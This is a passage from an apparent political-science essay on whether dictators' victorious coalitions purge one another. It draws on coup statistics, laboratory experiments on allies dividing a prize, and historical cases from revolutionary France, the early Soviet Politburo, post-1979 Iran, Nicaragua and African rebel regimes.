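Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several colleagues, also shows how little a leader must pay to keep divided followers loyal. The leader needs the support of W people, chosen from a larger pool of S. Suppose W is 10, S is 100 and the government's revenue is 100. In the version that Gehlbach and colleagues set out, a challenger can promise each of his backers at most 10. But once he has won, he may prefer other people, so each backer has only a 10 in 100 chance of still being in the group.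 The promise is therefore worth 1 on average, and the leader can keep his supporters loyal by paying them 1 each, which leaves 90 for himself.

In this model, the incumbent's supporters can rely on their places because he has already sorted them and kept the ones he likes. Members of a victorious coalition lack that assurance because their leader was the challenger until recently and has yet to choose which of them to keep.

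### How dictators lose power

Allies sometimes overcome these obstacles. In his 2009 article, Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1945 and 2002 and whose manner of exit he could clearly establish.

| How they lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders, usually called a coup | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
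| Assassination outside a coup or uprising | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed more than six times as many of these dictators as popular uprisings did. This is good evidence that a dictator should fear the people around him, but the 68 per cent excludes leaders who died naturally in office or left through an election, a vote of the ruling body or a regular succession. "Insiders" also includes members of the army and security forces, some of whom may never have belonged to the ruling coalition.

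Using data for 1946 to 2008 from Svolik's 2012 book, Gehlbach and colleagues report that about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships broke official rules or established conventions. If insiders were responsible for roughly 68 per cent of those, they brought about a little under half of all the changes. This estimate is rough because it combines two samples, but it better describes how an average dictatorship changes hands than the 68 per cent does. Neither figure is the chance that a particular dictator will face a coup, since both cover only leaders who have already left office.

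### Does this theory exaggerate violence?

About one-third of the leadership changes in the book's data involved overt violence, and most days in most dictatorships pass without a coup or a purge. In *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, Baturo and Olar (2026) argue that research on dictatorships overstates conflict within the elite. They describe dictators as managers who appoint, promote, move and retire people, often for ordinary reasons such as old age or a mistake at work.

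Their main example is Alexander Lukashenko, who has ruled Belarus since 1994. Of the eight men who headed his security police up to 2020, only one simply retired. Two became secretary of the Security Council, one became defence minister, two became ambassadors and two took over important state companies. When huge protests followed the rigged election of 2020, Lukashenko was visibly shaken by his officials' failure to foresee them, but he moved those responsible to other jobs instead of purging them. Hardly anyone in the elite deserted him.

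Baturo and Olar then tested the idea on the cabinets of autocracies between 1967 and 2020, and separately on communist politburos. Dictators who relied on reshuffles tended to last longer, while those who relied on dismissals were more likely to lose office. The suggested reason is that officials judge their own prospects by what happens to their colleagues. They think they will probably keep a place in the regime if they see colleagues reshuffled, but doubt it if they see them dismissed. In *Trends in Political Science Research*, a review of work published between 2018 and 2025, Song finds a similar interest in routine, contingency and non-rational decisions among studies of autocratic elites.

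Defenders of the more violent picture can reply that a rare event can still shape behaviour. In the simplified model, no coups occur once the leader reaches 70, but his allies put up with him only because they know how a coup would probably end. Lukashenko's reshuffles can be read in the same way. Baturo and Olar themselves argue that the frequent moves kept officials from building power bases from which to challenge him. He would have had little reason to take this precaution if no official could ever be dangerous.

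This reply is persuasive about Belarus, but if coups are evidence of a struggle for power and calm is evidence that everyone fears such a struggle, then nothing could count against the theory. The finding on dismissals is more useful because it could have come out the other way. If fear alone had kept officials in line, leaders who dismissed more of them might have been safer, but they were not. Baturo and Olar accounted for failed coups and other known threats, although a dictator may also dismiss people because of dangers that researchers cannot measure. Their result fits well with Svolik's account of allies who watch for signs, if a colleague's dismissal is one of those signs.

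A reshuffle harms an official much less than a purge, but it still weakens him. In 2024 Vladimir Putin moved Sergei Shoigu from the Russian defence ministry to the post of Security Council secretary. A minister moved this way keeps his rank and his access to the president but loses day-to-day control of the army, so the president can more easily remove him altogether later.

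## Do winning allies fight each other in experiments?

Nobody can tell from the records why Saddam turned on al-Tikriti. He may have wanted more power, feared a coup or disliked the man, and these motives would have looked much the same from outside. Economists have tried to isolate the desire for a bigger share by paying strangers to play games in which allies win a prize together and must then divide it. The players have no old grudges and nothing to fear except a smaller payment, so if they still fight, the prize alone may explain why.

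### Two allies and one prize

Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Brothers in arms*, set two allies, A and B, against a lone opponent, C, for a prize of 450 points. Each player privately chose to spend between 0 and 250 points on winning, and lost those points whatever the result. A wheel on the screen then picked the winning side at random, with each side's chance equal to its share of all the points spent. If the allies spent 100 between them and C spent 50, the allies would win two times in three. C kept the whole prize if he won. If the allies won, what happened next depended on the version of the game:

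- In the sharing version, each ally received 225.
- In the fighting version, the allies spent points again in a second contest of the same kind, this time against each other, and one of them took all 450.
- In the strangers version, two people who had not been allies played only that second contest.

In a fourth version, with a shared prize of 900, players roughly doubled their spending, so they were evidently paying attention to the money. According to the 2010 working paper, 240 students in Munich each played one version for 12 rounds with changing partners and earned about 14 euros on average.

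If the players care only about money, we can work out what each should spend in the second contest. When one player spends y points and the other z, an extra point raises the first player's expected winnings by 450z/(y + z)². Spending more stops being worthwhile when this equals 1, which happens when both spend 112.5. Each then has an even chance of winning 450, which is worth 225, or 112.5 after subtracting what they spent. Beating C is therefore worth 225 to an ally who expects to share but only 112.5 to one who expects a fight.

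Free riding between the allies limits their predicted joint spending to 50 in the sharing version, and the prospect of fighting each other cuts it to 18. C's expected profit therefore rises from 200 points to 288, while the allies' combined profit falls from 100 to 27.

| Who spends | Predicted points | Approximate average in the working paper, rounds 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Both allies against C, sharing version | 50 | 148 |
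| C, sharing version | 100 | 137 |
| Both allies against C, fighting version | 18 | 134 |
| C, fighting version | 72 | 165 |
| Each ally against the other, fighting version | 112.5 | 172 |
| Each player, strangers version | 112.5 | 180 |

Everyone spent far more than predicted. This is normal in such games and may mean that people enjoy winning for its own sake.

In the working paper, allies together spent only slightly less in the fighting version than in the sharing version, and former allies spent slightly less against each other than strangers did. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers concluded in the abstract that a future fight between allies does not discourage them from making a large joint effort.

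They reversed this conclusion in the published article. Former allies fought each other harder than strangers did, and they put less effort into beating C because they expected this fight. Both findings already appear in a 2012 conference version by Konrad, Ke and Morath. Because the published findings take precedence, the right-hand column of the table is only a rough guide to how much people spend in such games.

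Sources differ on how much the allies spent in the sharing version. In the working paper, each ally spent about half as much as the lone player, so together they roughly matched him. A summary from the researchers' institute, the Max Planck Society's *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), reports that the two together spent only half as much as he did. Because the reported results differ this much, the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

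In the working paper, Ke and colleagues suggested two reasons why former allies might fight harder than strangers without bearing each other any ill will. People who spend heavily are more likely to end up in a winning alliance, and they will probably spend heavily again. Others may be trying to win back what they spent on beating C. The paper also found that, in the first six rounds, players spent more against a partner who had contributed a lot to the alliance. They apparently took his effort as a sign of how hard he would fight them, and gratitude did not outweigh this concern. An officer who fights brilliantly in a revolution may alarm his colleagues for the same reason.

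When asked afterwards, 37.5 per cent of the allies in the fighting version said they had tried to keep their spending low so that both players would earn more, compared with 16.7 per cent of strangers.

### When allies can choose peace

Allies in the fighting version could choose to spend little, but they had no option to agree to divide the prize. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) gave winning allies that option. The figures here come from an earlier version of the paper, *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2013), which has the same main conclusions as the published abstract.

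The 282 students played 24 rounds for the same prize of 450. After a victory over C, each ally voted to split the prize or fight for all of it. If the two disagreed, they fought nine times in ten, so one ally could usually start a fight alone. An ally who cared only about money should have voted to split, because an equal split was worth 225 to each ally and a fight was worth only 112.5.

In another version of the game, a peaceful split gave 70 per cent of the prize to one ally and 30 per cent to the other. The computer assigned the shares at random and revealed who got which only after the victory. Even the smaller share, 135, was more than 112.5.

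| Version | Allies who voted to fight | Winning alliances that fought |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| Shares of 70% and 30% | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal shares, with private declarations | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal shares, with public declarations | 14.4% | 25.4% |

When the shares were equal, about three-quarters of the winning alliances divided the prize peacefully. Unequal shares more than doubled the rate of fighting, mainly because allies offered 30 per cent chose to fight. These allies gave up more than the theory implies. Former allies spent an average of 165 points on these fights, so someone with an even chance of winning could expect to win 225 points but keep only about 60, less than half of the 135 he had turned down. Those who refused 30 per cent may have disliked getting so much less than their partners, or enjoyed the contest itself.

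The allies seem to have expected this. Each spent roughly 17 points less on beating C when the shares would be unequal, although nobody yet knew who would get the smaller share.

The two allies were equally strong in a fight, so the unequal split did not match their strength. A weak member of a ruling coalition might accept a small share that matched his power, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, so the experiment is better evidence about a member who gets less than he thinks he could win by force.

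An ally who had spent 50 points more than his partner on beating C was also roughly five percentage points more likely to vote for a fight. Once a fight began, both sides spent more if their earlier contributions had been far apart. The heavier contributor may have felt entitled to the prize or wanted to punish a free rider. This evidence is weaker than the result on shares, because the players chose their own contributions and people who contribute unequally may differ in other ways.

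In the last two versions, the allies declared before facing C whether they intended to split the prize or fight over it, but the declarations were not binding. When the partner could see them, 89 per cent promised to split, compared with 81 per cent when only the experimenters could. But public promises did not make peace more likely. About one in ten members of winning alliances had publicly promised to split and then voted to fight.

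Most players who promised peace kept their word, but about as many players chose peace when nobody had promised anything. A historian who looked only at the kept promises could therefore overestimate their effect. Open threats were rare, but when a player publicly declared that he would fight his partner, the partner spent about 31 points less on beating C. A member of a real alliance who plans to turn on his friends thus has good reason to hide it.

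### A partner who is too strong

The allies in these games were equally strong, unlike the members of most ruling coalitions. Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when one possible partner is much stronger than the others in *Too Big to Prevail*. They had 240 people in Wuhan divide a prize by voting in groups of four. Each group had three weak players with 4 votes each and one strong player with either 7 or 9. A coalition needed more than half the votes, so the strong player could win with any one weak player, or the three weak players could win together.

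In some groups, players proposed a coalition and a binding division of the prize together. In others, they formed the coalition first and divided the prize afterwards, when a proposal needed more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes. Under that rule, a player with 7 votes needed the agreement of a partner with 4, because a division took more than 7.3 votes to pass. With 9 votes and the same partner, the threshold was 8.7, so the stronger player could pass a division alone and keep the whole prize.

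| When the coalition divided the prize | Chance that a 7-vote player was in the winning coalition | Chance that a 9-vote player was |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, with a binding agreement | 86% | 95% |
| Afterwards | 93% | 49% |
| Afterwards, but players could make promises first | 91% | 40% |

Extra power did not hurt the strong player when he could commit in advance. When he couldn't, extra power cut his chance of being in the winning coalition almost in half and reduced his average share of the prize from 47 to 32 per cent. He still earned more on average than a weak player, who got 22 per cent, but weak players were in the winning coalition more often. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, too, the strongest member can lose his place because nobody believes his offers.

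Talking beforehand didn't help the strong player. When players with 9 votes promised a particular division and then joined a winning coalition, they proposed a less generous division 56 per cent of the time. On average they asked for 49 per cent of the prize in their messages and 70 per cent once they were in the coalition. Not every strong player was greedy. In the groups without messages, a weak player who joined a 9-vote player received 26 per cent on average when the strong player could have left him nothing. But the weak players were right to be careful, because each received 33 per cent in a coalition of three weak players.

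The players in Wuhan were choosing partners, and a coalition member who had no say in the final division could lose his share but could not be expelled. Jandoc and Juarez (2019) tested expulsion directly in *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, using a simple version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Three players had powers of 20, 35 and 45. As with members 3, 4 and 5 in that model, any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker, so players who look ahead should keep all three.

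Many players expelled someone anyway. All three stayed together in at most about half of the games, and about half of the weakest players accepted an offer to form a pair. Some may have trusted their partner to be fair, and others probably hadn't thought about the next step. Raising the prize from $5 to as much as $50 helped only slightly.

Coalitions of three became more common as people gained experience. A real minister is unlikely to get this practice, because if he helps to remove the wrong colleague, he may be removed himself before he can try again. Fear of being next may therefore protect members of a real coalition less reliably than the model implies.

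### What the laboratory leaves out

These experiments are good evidence that the incentive to take a larger share can produce conflict by itself. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of a game, so they could change one rule at a time and see what difference it made. Nobody can do this with real juntas. However, the percentages apply only to the games, so we have no reason to expect a quarter of victorious coalitions to split just because a quarter of equal-share alliances fought in Munich.

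The allies in Munich were anonymous students who interacted through a computer, which assigned them a new partner every round. Comrades who have spent years together in prison or in the mountains may be more loyal to each other, or may have come to hate each other. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) let players decide whether to form an alliance and found signs that those who chose to do so put in extra effort. But weakly motivated players had a reason to join alliances and let others do the work, while strong players preferred to stand alone. Letting people choose whether to ally could therefore increase both commitment and the unequal contributions that accompanied fighting in the other study.

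The players also had no ideology at stake. In a real coalition, a shared ideology might lead a member to accept a small share of the spoils, but a dispute over doctrine could split allies who agree about money.

Students in the Munich games risked losing a few euros, while a minister who loses a power struggle can be killed. The greater danger might make him more willing to accept an unfair division, but it could also make him strike first if he thought a colleague was about to move against him. The men Saddam summoned to the hall in Baghdad in 1979 had no warning, but in the games both allies knew when a fight was coming and chose their spending at the same moment, so neither could strike first.

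## Which victorious coalitions have split, and which have held?

Many of the men who founded the French Republic in September 1792 had known each other for years and belonged to the same political club, the Jacobins. Within two years they had guillotined the leaders of four of their own factions. France is the best-known case of victors destroying one another, and Russia after 1917 and Iran after 1979 are probably the next best known. These cases show how alliances change from one purge to the next, but they are a poor guide to how often purges happen.

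### France, 1792 to 1794

An elected assembly, the Convention, governed the new republic. At first its most influential group was the Girondins, a loose group around the journalist Jacques-Pierre Brissot. Their rivals, the Montagnards, included Georges Danton and Maximilien Robespierre. Both groups wanted a republic, but they fell out over whether to execute the king and how far to give in to the militants who ran the city government of Paris.

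In April 1793 the Convention gave itself the power to try members it strongly suspected of helping the enemy. The Girondins used this power first, against the radical journalist Jean-Paul Marat, but the court acquitted him. On 2 June armed Parisians surrounded the Convention and forced it to order the arrest of 29 Girondin deputies. About twenty of the group's leaders were executed on 31 October.

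The Montagnards had needed the Paris militants for this. The militants, whose best-known leader was the journalist Jacques Hébert, now wanted harsher measures against hoarders and the Church, while Danton's friends wanted the executions to slow down. One of them, Camille Desmoulins, started a newspaper in December 1793 that attacked Hébert's faction, and Robespierre approved the first issues before they appeared. Hébert was guillotined on 24 March 1794, and Danton and Desmoulins on 5 April. Robert Lindet, who sat with Robespierre on the governing Committee of Public Safety, refused to sign the order for Danton's arrest and was not punished.

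On 26 July Robespierre told the Convention that there were conspirators among its members but refused to name them. Any deputy who had quarrelled with him could now fear that he was one of the accused. The next day, deputies who agreed on little else shouted him down and ordered his arrest. The city government tried to save him by calling out the armed men of the city's 48 districts, but most sent nobody. Robespierre had helped to kill the popular leaders who might have rallied these men. He was executed on 28 July.

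Each purge thus removed people the next victim would have needed. Danton's friends helped destroy Hébert without working out who would then be the largest remaining obstacle to the Committee, much like the players in Jandoc and Juarez's experiment who expelled the wrong partner. Fear did at least as much as greed to bring down Robespierre.

Some seventy deputies from the losing side also returned to the Convention in December 1794. They had been imprisoned for protesting against the arrest of the Girondins, and Robespierre had prevented their trial. In April 1795 the Convention ordered the deportation of three of Robespierre's former colleagues on the Committee, although all three had turned against him in time to survive his fall.

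### The Bolsheviks, 1922 to 1938

In April 1922, Lenin's party elected seven full members to the Politburo, its small governing committee, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Politburo Composition 1917 1949*. Lenin had his first stroke the following month.

| Full member in April 1922 | Left the Politburo | How he died |
|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Lenin | 1924 | Illness, 1924 |
| Leon Trotsky | 1926 | Murder by a Soviet agent in Mexico, 1940 |
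| Grigory Zinoviev | 1926 | Execution, 1936 |
| Lev Kamenev | 1926 | Execution, 1936 |
| Mikhail Tomsky | 1930 | Suicide while under suspicion, 1936 |
| Alexei Rykov | 1930 | Execution, 1938 |
| Joseph Stalin | 1953 | Illness, 1953 |

The alliances changed in the following order:

1. From 1923, Zinoviev, Kamenev and Stalin combined against Trotsky, who ran the army and seemed the natural successor to Lenin. Trotsky gave up the war ministry in January 1925.
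2. Zinoviev and Kamenev then turned against Stalin, who defeated them at the party congress of December 1925 with the help of Rykov, Tomsky and Nikolai Bukharin, the party's leading theorist.
3. In 1926 Zinoviev and Kamenev joined Trotsky, the man they had just brought down. All three lost their Politburo seats that year, and the party expelled them in 1927.
4. In 1928 and 1929 Stalin broke with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky over his use of force to take grain from the peasants. Bukharin secretly approached Kamenev for help, but by then Kamenev had no power to lend him.

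At the party congress of 1925, Stalin explained why he had refused Zinoviev's demand to expel Trotsky from the party. If they cut off one member today, another tomorrow and a third the day after, he asked, what would be left of the party? He was right about the danger, and many of his listeners were later purged themselves. But they had reason to back him at the time, because Zinoviev had been the one asking for expulsions.

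No one was killed over these defeats at the time. Zinoviev was executed ten years after he lost his seat, another example of the long gap Matthews found between a purge and its worst consequences.

After 1934 Stalin turned on people who had supported him throughout. The Central Committee elected that year, the body from which the party drew its leaders, had 139 members. By March 1939 the state had executed 94 of them, according to *The Soviet Elite, 1917–1991* (Mawdsley and White, 2000). *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025) traced the 1,863 army officers who held a general's rank in 1936. Almost half of them were executed within two years.

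Voting to execute a colleague did not protect a leader from execution. In early 1937, General Iona Yakir was among those on a Central Committee commission who voted to have Bukharin and Rykov shot. Yakir himself was shot that June, nine months before they were.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin used the Politburo as an example in their 2008 article on coalitions. Of the 40 members appointed between 1919 and 1952, 12 survived through 1952. Of the 28 who died, 17 were executed by decision of the Politburo itself. Some of the other 11 may have died of ordinary causes over so long a period, and by 1937 Stalin mostly made the Politburo's decisions. Even so, the number of executions is unusual, because the dictatorships that Goldring and Matthews reviewed usually imprisoned purged officials.

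### Iran, 1979 to 1983

The movement that overthrew the Shah in February 1979 was much broader than the Bolshevik party. It included liberals, clerics, communists and the Mojahedin, an armed group that combined Islam with left-wing politics. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the movement, chose the liberal Mehdi Bazargan as prime minister. Meanwhile, Khomeini's clerical followers founded the Islamic Republican Party and gained control of the revolutionary courts and a new armed force, the Revolutionary Guard.

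Bazargan resigned in November, after nine months in office, when students seized the American embassy and Khomeini supported them. The Mojahedin and the communist Tudeh party both welcomed the seizure, although Bazargan was the politician most likely to have tolerated them.

Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, an economist who had been close to Khomeini in exile, won the presidency in January 1980 with about three-quarters of the vote. The clerical party won the parliamentary elections and forced him to accept a prime minister he despised. Iraq invaded that September, and the two sides quarreled over the war instead of reconciling. Bani-Sadr turned for help to the Mojahedin, who could draw crowds and had weapons. In June 1981 Khomeini took away his command of the armed forces, parliament declared him unfit for office, and the Revolutionary Guard fired on a huge Mojahedin demonstration. Bani-Sadr fled to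 Paris with the Mojahedin's leader.

On 28 June a bomb killed the head of the clerical party, Mohammad Beheshti, and more than seventy others, and in August another killed the new president and prime minister. The government blamed the Mojahedin and executed well over two thousand people within a year. Although Tudeh had backed the clerics against Bazargan and then against Bani-Sadr, the government arrested Tudeh's leaders in February 1983 and banned the party in May.

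The clerics' opponents might have been strong enough to stop them if they had united, at least in 1979. They never did, because each distrusted the others more than it feared Khomeini, the problem Kaire describes in divided elites. What happened to a man after he lost also depended heavily on how he lost. Bazargan, who resigned without a fight, sat in parliament until 1984 and died of natural causes in 1995.

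### Revolutionary regimes that lasted

In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way (2022) argue that revolutions tend to produce unusually cohesive elites, and that purges of fellow revolutionaries are less common than many people believe. They count only social revolutions, in which a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrows the old order and then rapidly transforms society. This excludes military coups, such as Iraq's in 1968.

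Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* reports 20 revolutionary regimes since 1900, all authoritarian. Two, in Finland and Hungary, collapsed within months and fell outside the main dataset of 355 autocracies. In that dataset, 71 per cent of revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of the others. Revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average, and the others lasted 15.

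*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) contains the statistical work behind the book. Comparing countries with similar income, growth, population and oil wealth, it estimates that revolutionary regimes have about a 74 per cent lower risk of breaking down at any given time than other autocracies. Many revolutionary regimes also have strong ruling parties, which help autocracies last, and the reduction is about 61 per cent after accounting for the type of regime. The lower figure may understate the effect, since a revolution can itself create the strong party. Coup attempts were about 43 per cent less likely under revolutionary regimes.

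This result depends heavily on a few cases. When Lachapelle and colleagues drop the four longest-lived revolutionary regimes (Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam) and account for regime type, the remaining difference could be due to chance. The test is harsh because it deliberately discards the best evidence for the theory. Still, predictions about the fate of the next revolutionary government can draw on only about twenty past ones.

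Levitsky and Way explain the pattern by the violence that revolutionaries provoke when they attack powerful interests, either by seizing property or by trying to export their revolution. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to civil or foreign war. Some governments lose and fall from power. Those that survive have united against a common enemy, built a new army loyal to the party and destroyed the organizations that might have opposed them.

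Levitsky and Way call an elite cohesive if its senior officials rarely defect to the opposition, even in a crisis. The definition allows for violent conflict inside the elite as long as the losers don't work against the regime. They even treat the purges under Stalin and Mao as evidence of cohesion, because the victims' colleagues did not break away. Trotsky, one of their examples, despised Stalin but pledged loyalty to Stalin's alliance after it had shut him out, because he feared that a split would expose the revolution to its foreign enemies.

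This kind of loyalty strengthens a regime but can be fatal to a member. A leader can purge more safely when he knows that his victims will not fight back and that their friends will stay in the coalition. An official therefore cannot infer from findings about cohesive elites that he is safe from his colleagues.

Levitsky and Way also write that Cuba, Mozambique, Nicaragua and Vietnam had no purges, which is too strong unless they mean only mass purges. Fidel Castro forced out Cuba's first revolutionary president, Manuel Urrutia, in July 1959, and one of Castro's leading commanders, Huber Matos, began a twenty-year prison sentence that December. But Cuba had nothing like Stalin's purges of 1937, and some leaderships did stay together. Vietnam's Communists removed Truong Chinh as party leader in 1956 after a disastrous land reform, but he kept his Politburo seat and led the party again thirty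 years later.

Nicaragua's Sandinistas are perhaps the clearest case of a coalition that held. The rebels had split into three factions in the 1970s. Before they took power in July 1979, they formed a directorate of nine with three men from each faction, and all nine were still in place when the Sandinistas lost the election of 1990. The arrangement looks like the stable group of three in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Men from different factions led the army and the police. The directorate's wider circle of allies did break up. Violeta Chamorro, a newspaper publisher who had sat on the first governing junta, resigned in 1980 and won the presidency in 1990.

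### Rebels who share power

Levitsky and Way stress what happens after a revolution, while Meng and Paine (2022), in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, put more weight on the fighting beforehand. They studied African governments from 1960 to 2017 and identified 21 rebel regimes, founded by the winners of a civil war or a war against a colonial power. Of the rebel regimes since independence, 78 per cent were still in power when the article appeared. Compared with other authoritarian regimes, rebel regimes had about a quarter of the odds of breaking down in a given year and slightly more than a quarter of the odds of a successful coup.

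Comparing rebel regimes with regimes born in coups is more useful here, because both began as victorious coalitions. Rebel regimes had an annual risk of breakdown about 7 percentage points lower and an annual risk of a successful coup 3.6 points lower. These gaps hardly shrank when Meng and Paine accounted for differences in wealth, population, ethnic and religious diversity, and colonial history.

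They attribute the gap to the way rebels fight. A rebel leader in a long war has to give his commanders real authority, or he will lose battles. Over the years, the leader and his commanders learn whether they can rely on each other, which plotters who met a few weeks before a coup have had no time to do. After victory, the rebels replace the old state's army with their own, so they already know the men with guns. The leader can then put a powerful comrade in charge of defence without much fear of a coup, and the comrade can believe that the offer will last.

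To test this, Meng and Paine recorded whether each regime had a defence minister other than the leader. Rebel regimes were more likely to have one, by 29 percentage points before accounting for other differences and 15 points afterwards. These ministers were often veterans. Among the first defence ministers listed for each country, 14 of the 18 whose record is known had been important figures in the war.

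The evidence that rebel regimes last is stronger than the evidence that power-sharing is the reason. With all the controls included, the winners of civil wars were not statistically significantly more likely than other rulers to appoint a separate defence minister. Yet their regimes were at least as durable as those founded by anti-colonial rebels, so something other than power-sharing at the defence ministry must have helped them.

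Some of the ministers' later careers also fit the theory poorly. Houari Boumedienne, Algeria's first defence minister after independence, overthrew President Ahmed Ben Bella in 1965. João Bernardo Vieira held the post in Guinea-Bissau until 1978 and led a coup against his old comrade Luís Cabral in 1980. In Eritrea, President Isaias Afwerki moved against the ministers. Petros Solomon and Mesfin Hagos, the country's first two defence ministers, had both fought beside him for decades, and in 2001 they signed a letter criticizing him. The government arrested Petros and has never tried him. Mesfin escaped arrest only because he was abroad.

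### Can both pictures be true?

A regime can survive the removal of most of its founders, as Iraq's did. The regime dates below come from Levitsky and Way.

| Regime | Period | What happened among the victors |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1915–2000 | Generals rebelled against President Venustiano Carranza in 1920, and he died in the revolt |
| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | Stalin outlived or killed all six of his colleagues from the Politburo of 1922 |
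| Angola | since 1975 | After a failed revolt by a former interior minister in 1977, the government killed thousands, many of them party members |
| Iran | since 1979 | The clerics drove out the liberals, Bani-Sadr, the Mojahedin and the communists by 1983 |
| Nicaragua | 1979–1990 | All nine members of the directorate kept their places |

In this table, the safest leadership belonged to the regime with the shortest life. Five hand-picked cases cannot establish a general relationship, though.

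Early purges may explain part of the later calm. Levitsky and Way report that Iran's elite suffered virtually no defections, often for decades, but this seems accurate only for those who remained after 1981. Bani-Sadr, the republic's first president, had by then fled abroad and allied himself with an armed opposition group. Once a ruling group has expelled everyone likely to defect, few of the rest will, and an observer who starts counting at that point will find the group remarkably united.

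Purging does not reliably bring stability, though. Baturo and Olar found that dictators who relied on dismissals were more likely to lose office, and Robespierre's last threats united his enemies against him. The datasets on revolutions and rebels cannot show how much early purges help, because they record when regimes and leaders fell but mostly omit what happened to everyone else.

The timing of the struggle may account for more of the difference. Levitsky and Way use the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between "Western" and "Eastern" revolutions. In Western revolutions, such as those in Russia and Iran, the rebels take the capital quickly and fight most of their war afterwards. In Eastern ones, such as those in China and Vietnam, most of the fighting comes first. Both can lead to durable regimes, but their members may face different risks. Allies who win quickly still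 have to settle who leads, and by then they control the courts, the prisons and the secret police. Rebels in a long war settle much of that question before they win.

Movements that settle their leadership before victory don't always do so gently. Frelimo, which won Mozambique's independence from Portugal, went through a bitter leadership struggle in 1969 and 1970, five years before it took power. A count of purges that starts at victory would leave that struggle out.

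### Which coalitions get remembered?

The victorious coalitions in France, Russia and Iran are famous partly because of their purges. Historians have much less to write about when a coalition divides the ministries, argues for twenty years and retires its members one by one. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 victorious coalitions purge their members violently, and that historians make 18 of these well known but only 8 of the other 80. Readers will then know of 26 coalitions, and 69 per cent of those will have had violent purges, compared with 20 per cent of all victorious coalitions.

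Datasets that include every regime of a certain kind avoid this mistake. Levitsky and Way also looked for revolutionary governments that fell too early to appear in the usual lists. They checked all 219 autocratic leaders who had held power for at least a day but less than a year, and found only the revolutionary governments in Finland and Hungary. The omission of short-lived governments is therefore unlikely to explain their main result.

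Another kind of selection happens before victory. Rebel movements that break apart from infighting usually lose, so they never enter a list of rebel regimes. Those that win a ten-year war have shown that they can stay together for ten years. Their later stability may therefore owe less to the war than to whatever kept them united during it, such as a gifted leader or a common language. If so, fighting for longer would not make a fragile coalition more stable.

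Meng and Paine tried to separate the effect of the war from the character of the country. European settlers in Africa fiercely resisted majority rule because they expected to lose their land. All seven territories with the largest settler populations had a major war of liberation, compared with one of the 25 with the smallest. Settlers went where the climate suited European farming, and politics did not determine the climate. Meng and Paine therefore used climate to predict where rebels would come to power, and found that the predicted countries had more durable regimes, by an even wider margin than in the simpler comparison.

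The method works only if a farming climate does not help regimes last in some other way. Meng and Paine calculate that the result would no longer be statistically significant at the usual level if other routes accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the climate's effect. The method also does not account for movements that fell apart during the war, since even in settler colonies only the winners founded regimes.

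### What seems to hold victors together

The evidence that a common enemy holds a victorious coalition together is mixed. France was at war with much of Europe throughout the purges of 1793 and 1794, and Iran's clerics drove out Bani-Sadr while Iraqi troops occupied part of the country. In both countries, the war made it easier to portray rivals as traitors. Meng and Paine compared the 11 African rebel regimes that faced a major armed challenge in their first five years with the 10 that did not, and the two groups were about equally durable. An outside threat probably does more to stop the losers of a power struggle from leaving than to stop the winners from punishing them.

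Coalitions seem more likely to hold when their members fought together for years under commanders with real authority, and those commanders kept some of it after the war. Stalin and Trotsky fought on the same side in the Russian Civil War but came out of it as enemies. By the time Stalin turned on his remaining colleagues, he controlled appointments and the secret police, and none of them had an armed force of his own. In Nicaragua, by contrast, no faction could have used both the army and the police against the others.

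Coalitions also seem more likely to hold when the victors mostly agree on who should rule. Iran's liberals, communists and clerics agreed on little except that the Shah must go, so victory removed their main reason for staying together. A narrow movement with one army and one chain of command has fewer disputes over power to settle. Ideological agreement alone is not enough, since the Bolsheviks were all Marxists and still killed one another.

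Levitsky and Way find that the unity of revolutionary elites fades as threats recede and the founders die, and that loyalty gradually comes to depend on ambition and patronage. Unity can also end while the founders are still in charge. China's leaders had fought together for about two decades before they won in 1949, and most of them worked together for another 17 years. Then Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, and Liu Shaoqi, who was head of state and had long been his chosen successor, died in custody in 1969.

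## How likely is a member to be purged, and who goes first?

To estimate an ordinary member's odds of being purged, researchers list everyone who sat on a ruling body, including those who retired quietly, and find out how each of them left. Famous cases such as Liu Shaoqi's don't show these odds. Estimates of a member's yearly chance of leaving range from about 3 per cent to more than 20 per cent, mostly because the studies count different things.

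### After a coup

Goldring and Matthews studied 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that came to power through regime change coups between 1948 and 2000. They followed each body only until its first leader left office. By then the leaders had expelled 31 members, or 10.7 per cent.

Goldring and Matthews expected leaders to purge civilian plotters first after a coup, and officers who did little in it last. They reasoned that leaders have grounds to remove the main plotters, who have shown that they will overthrow a ruler and have the strongest claim to share power with the new one. But leaders also need officers and security chiefs to help them against uprisings and foreign enemies.

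| Group | Members | Expelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and security members who were key plotters | 82 | 14 | 17.1% |
| Civilians who were not key plotters | 84 | 12 | 14.3% |
| Civilians who were key plotters | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |
| Other military and security members | 114 | 4 | 3.5% |

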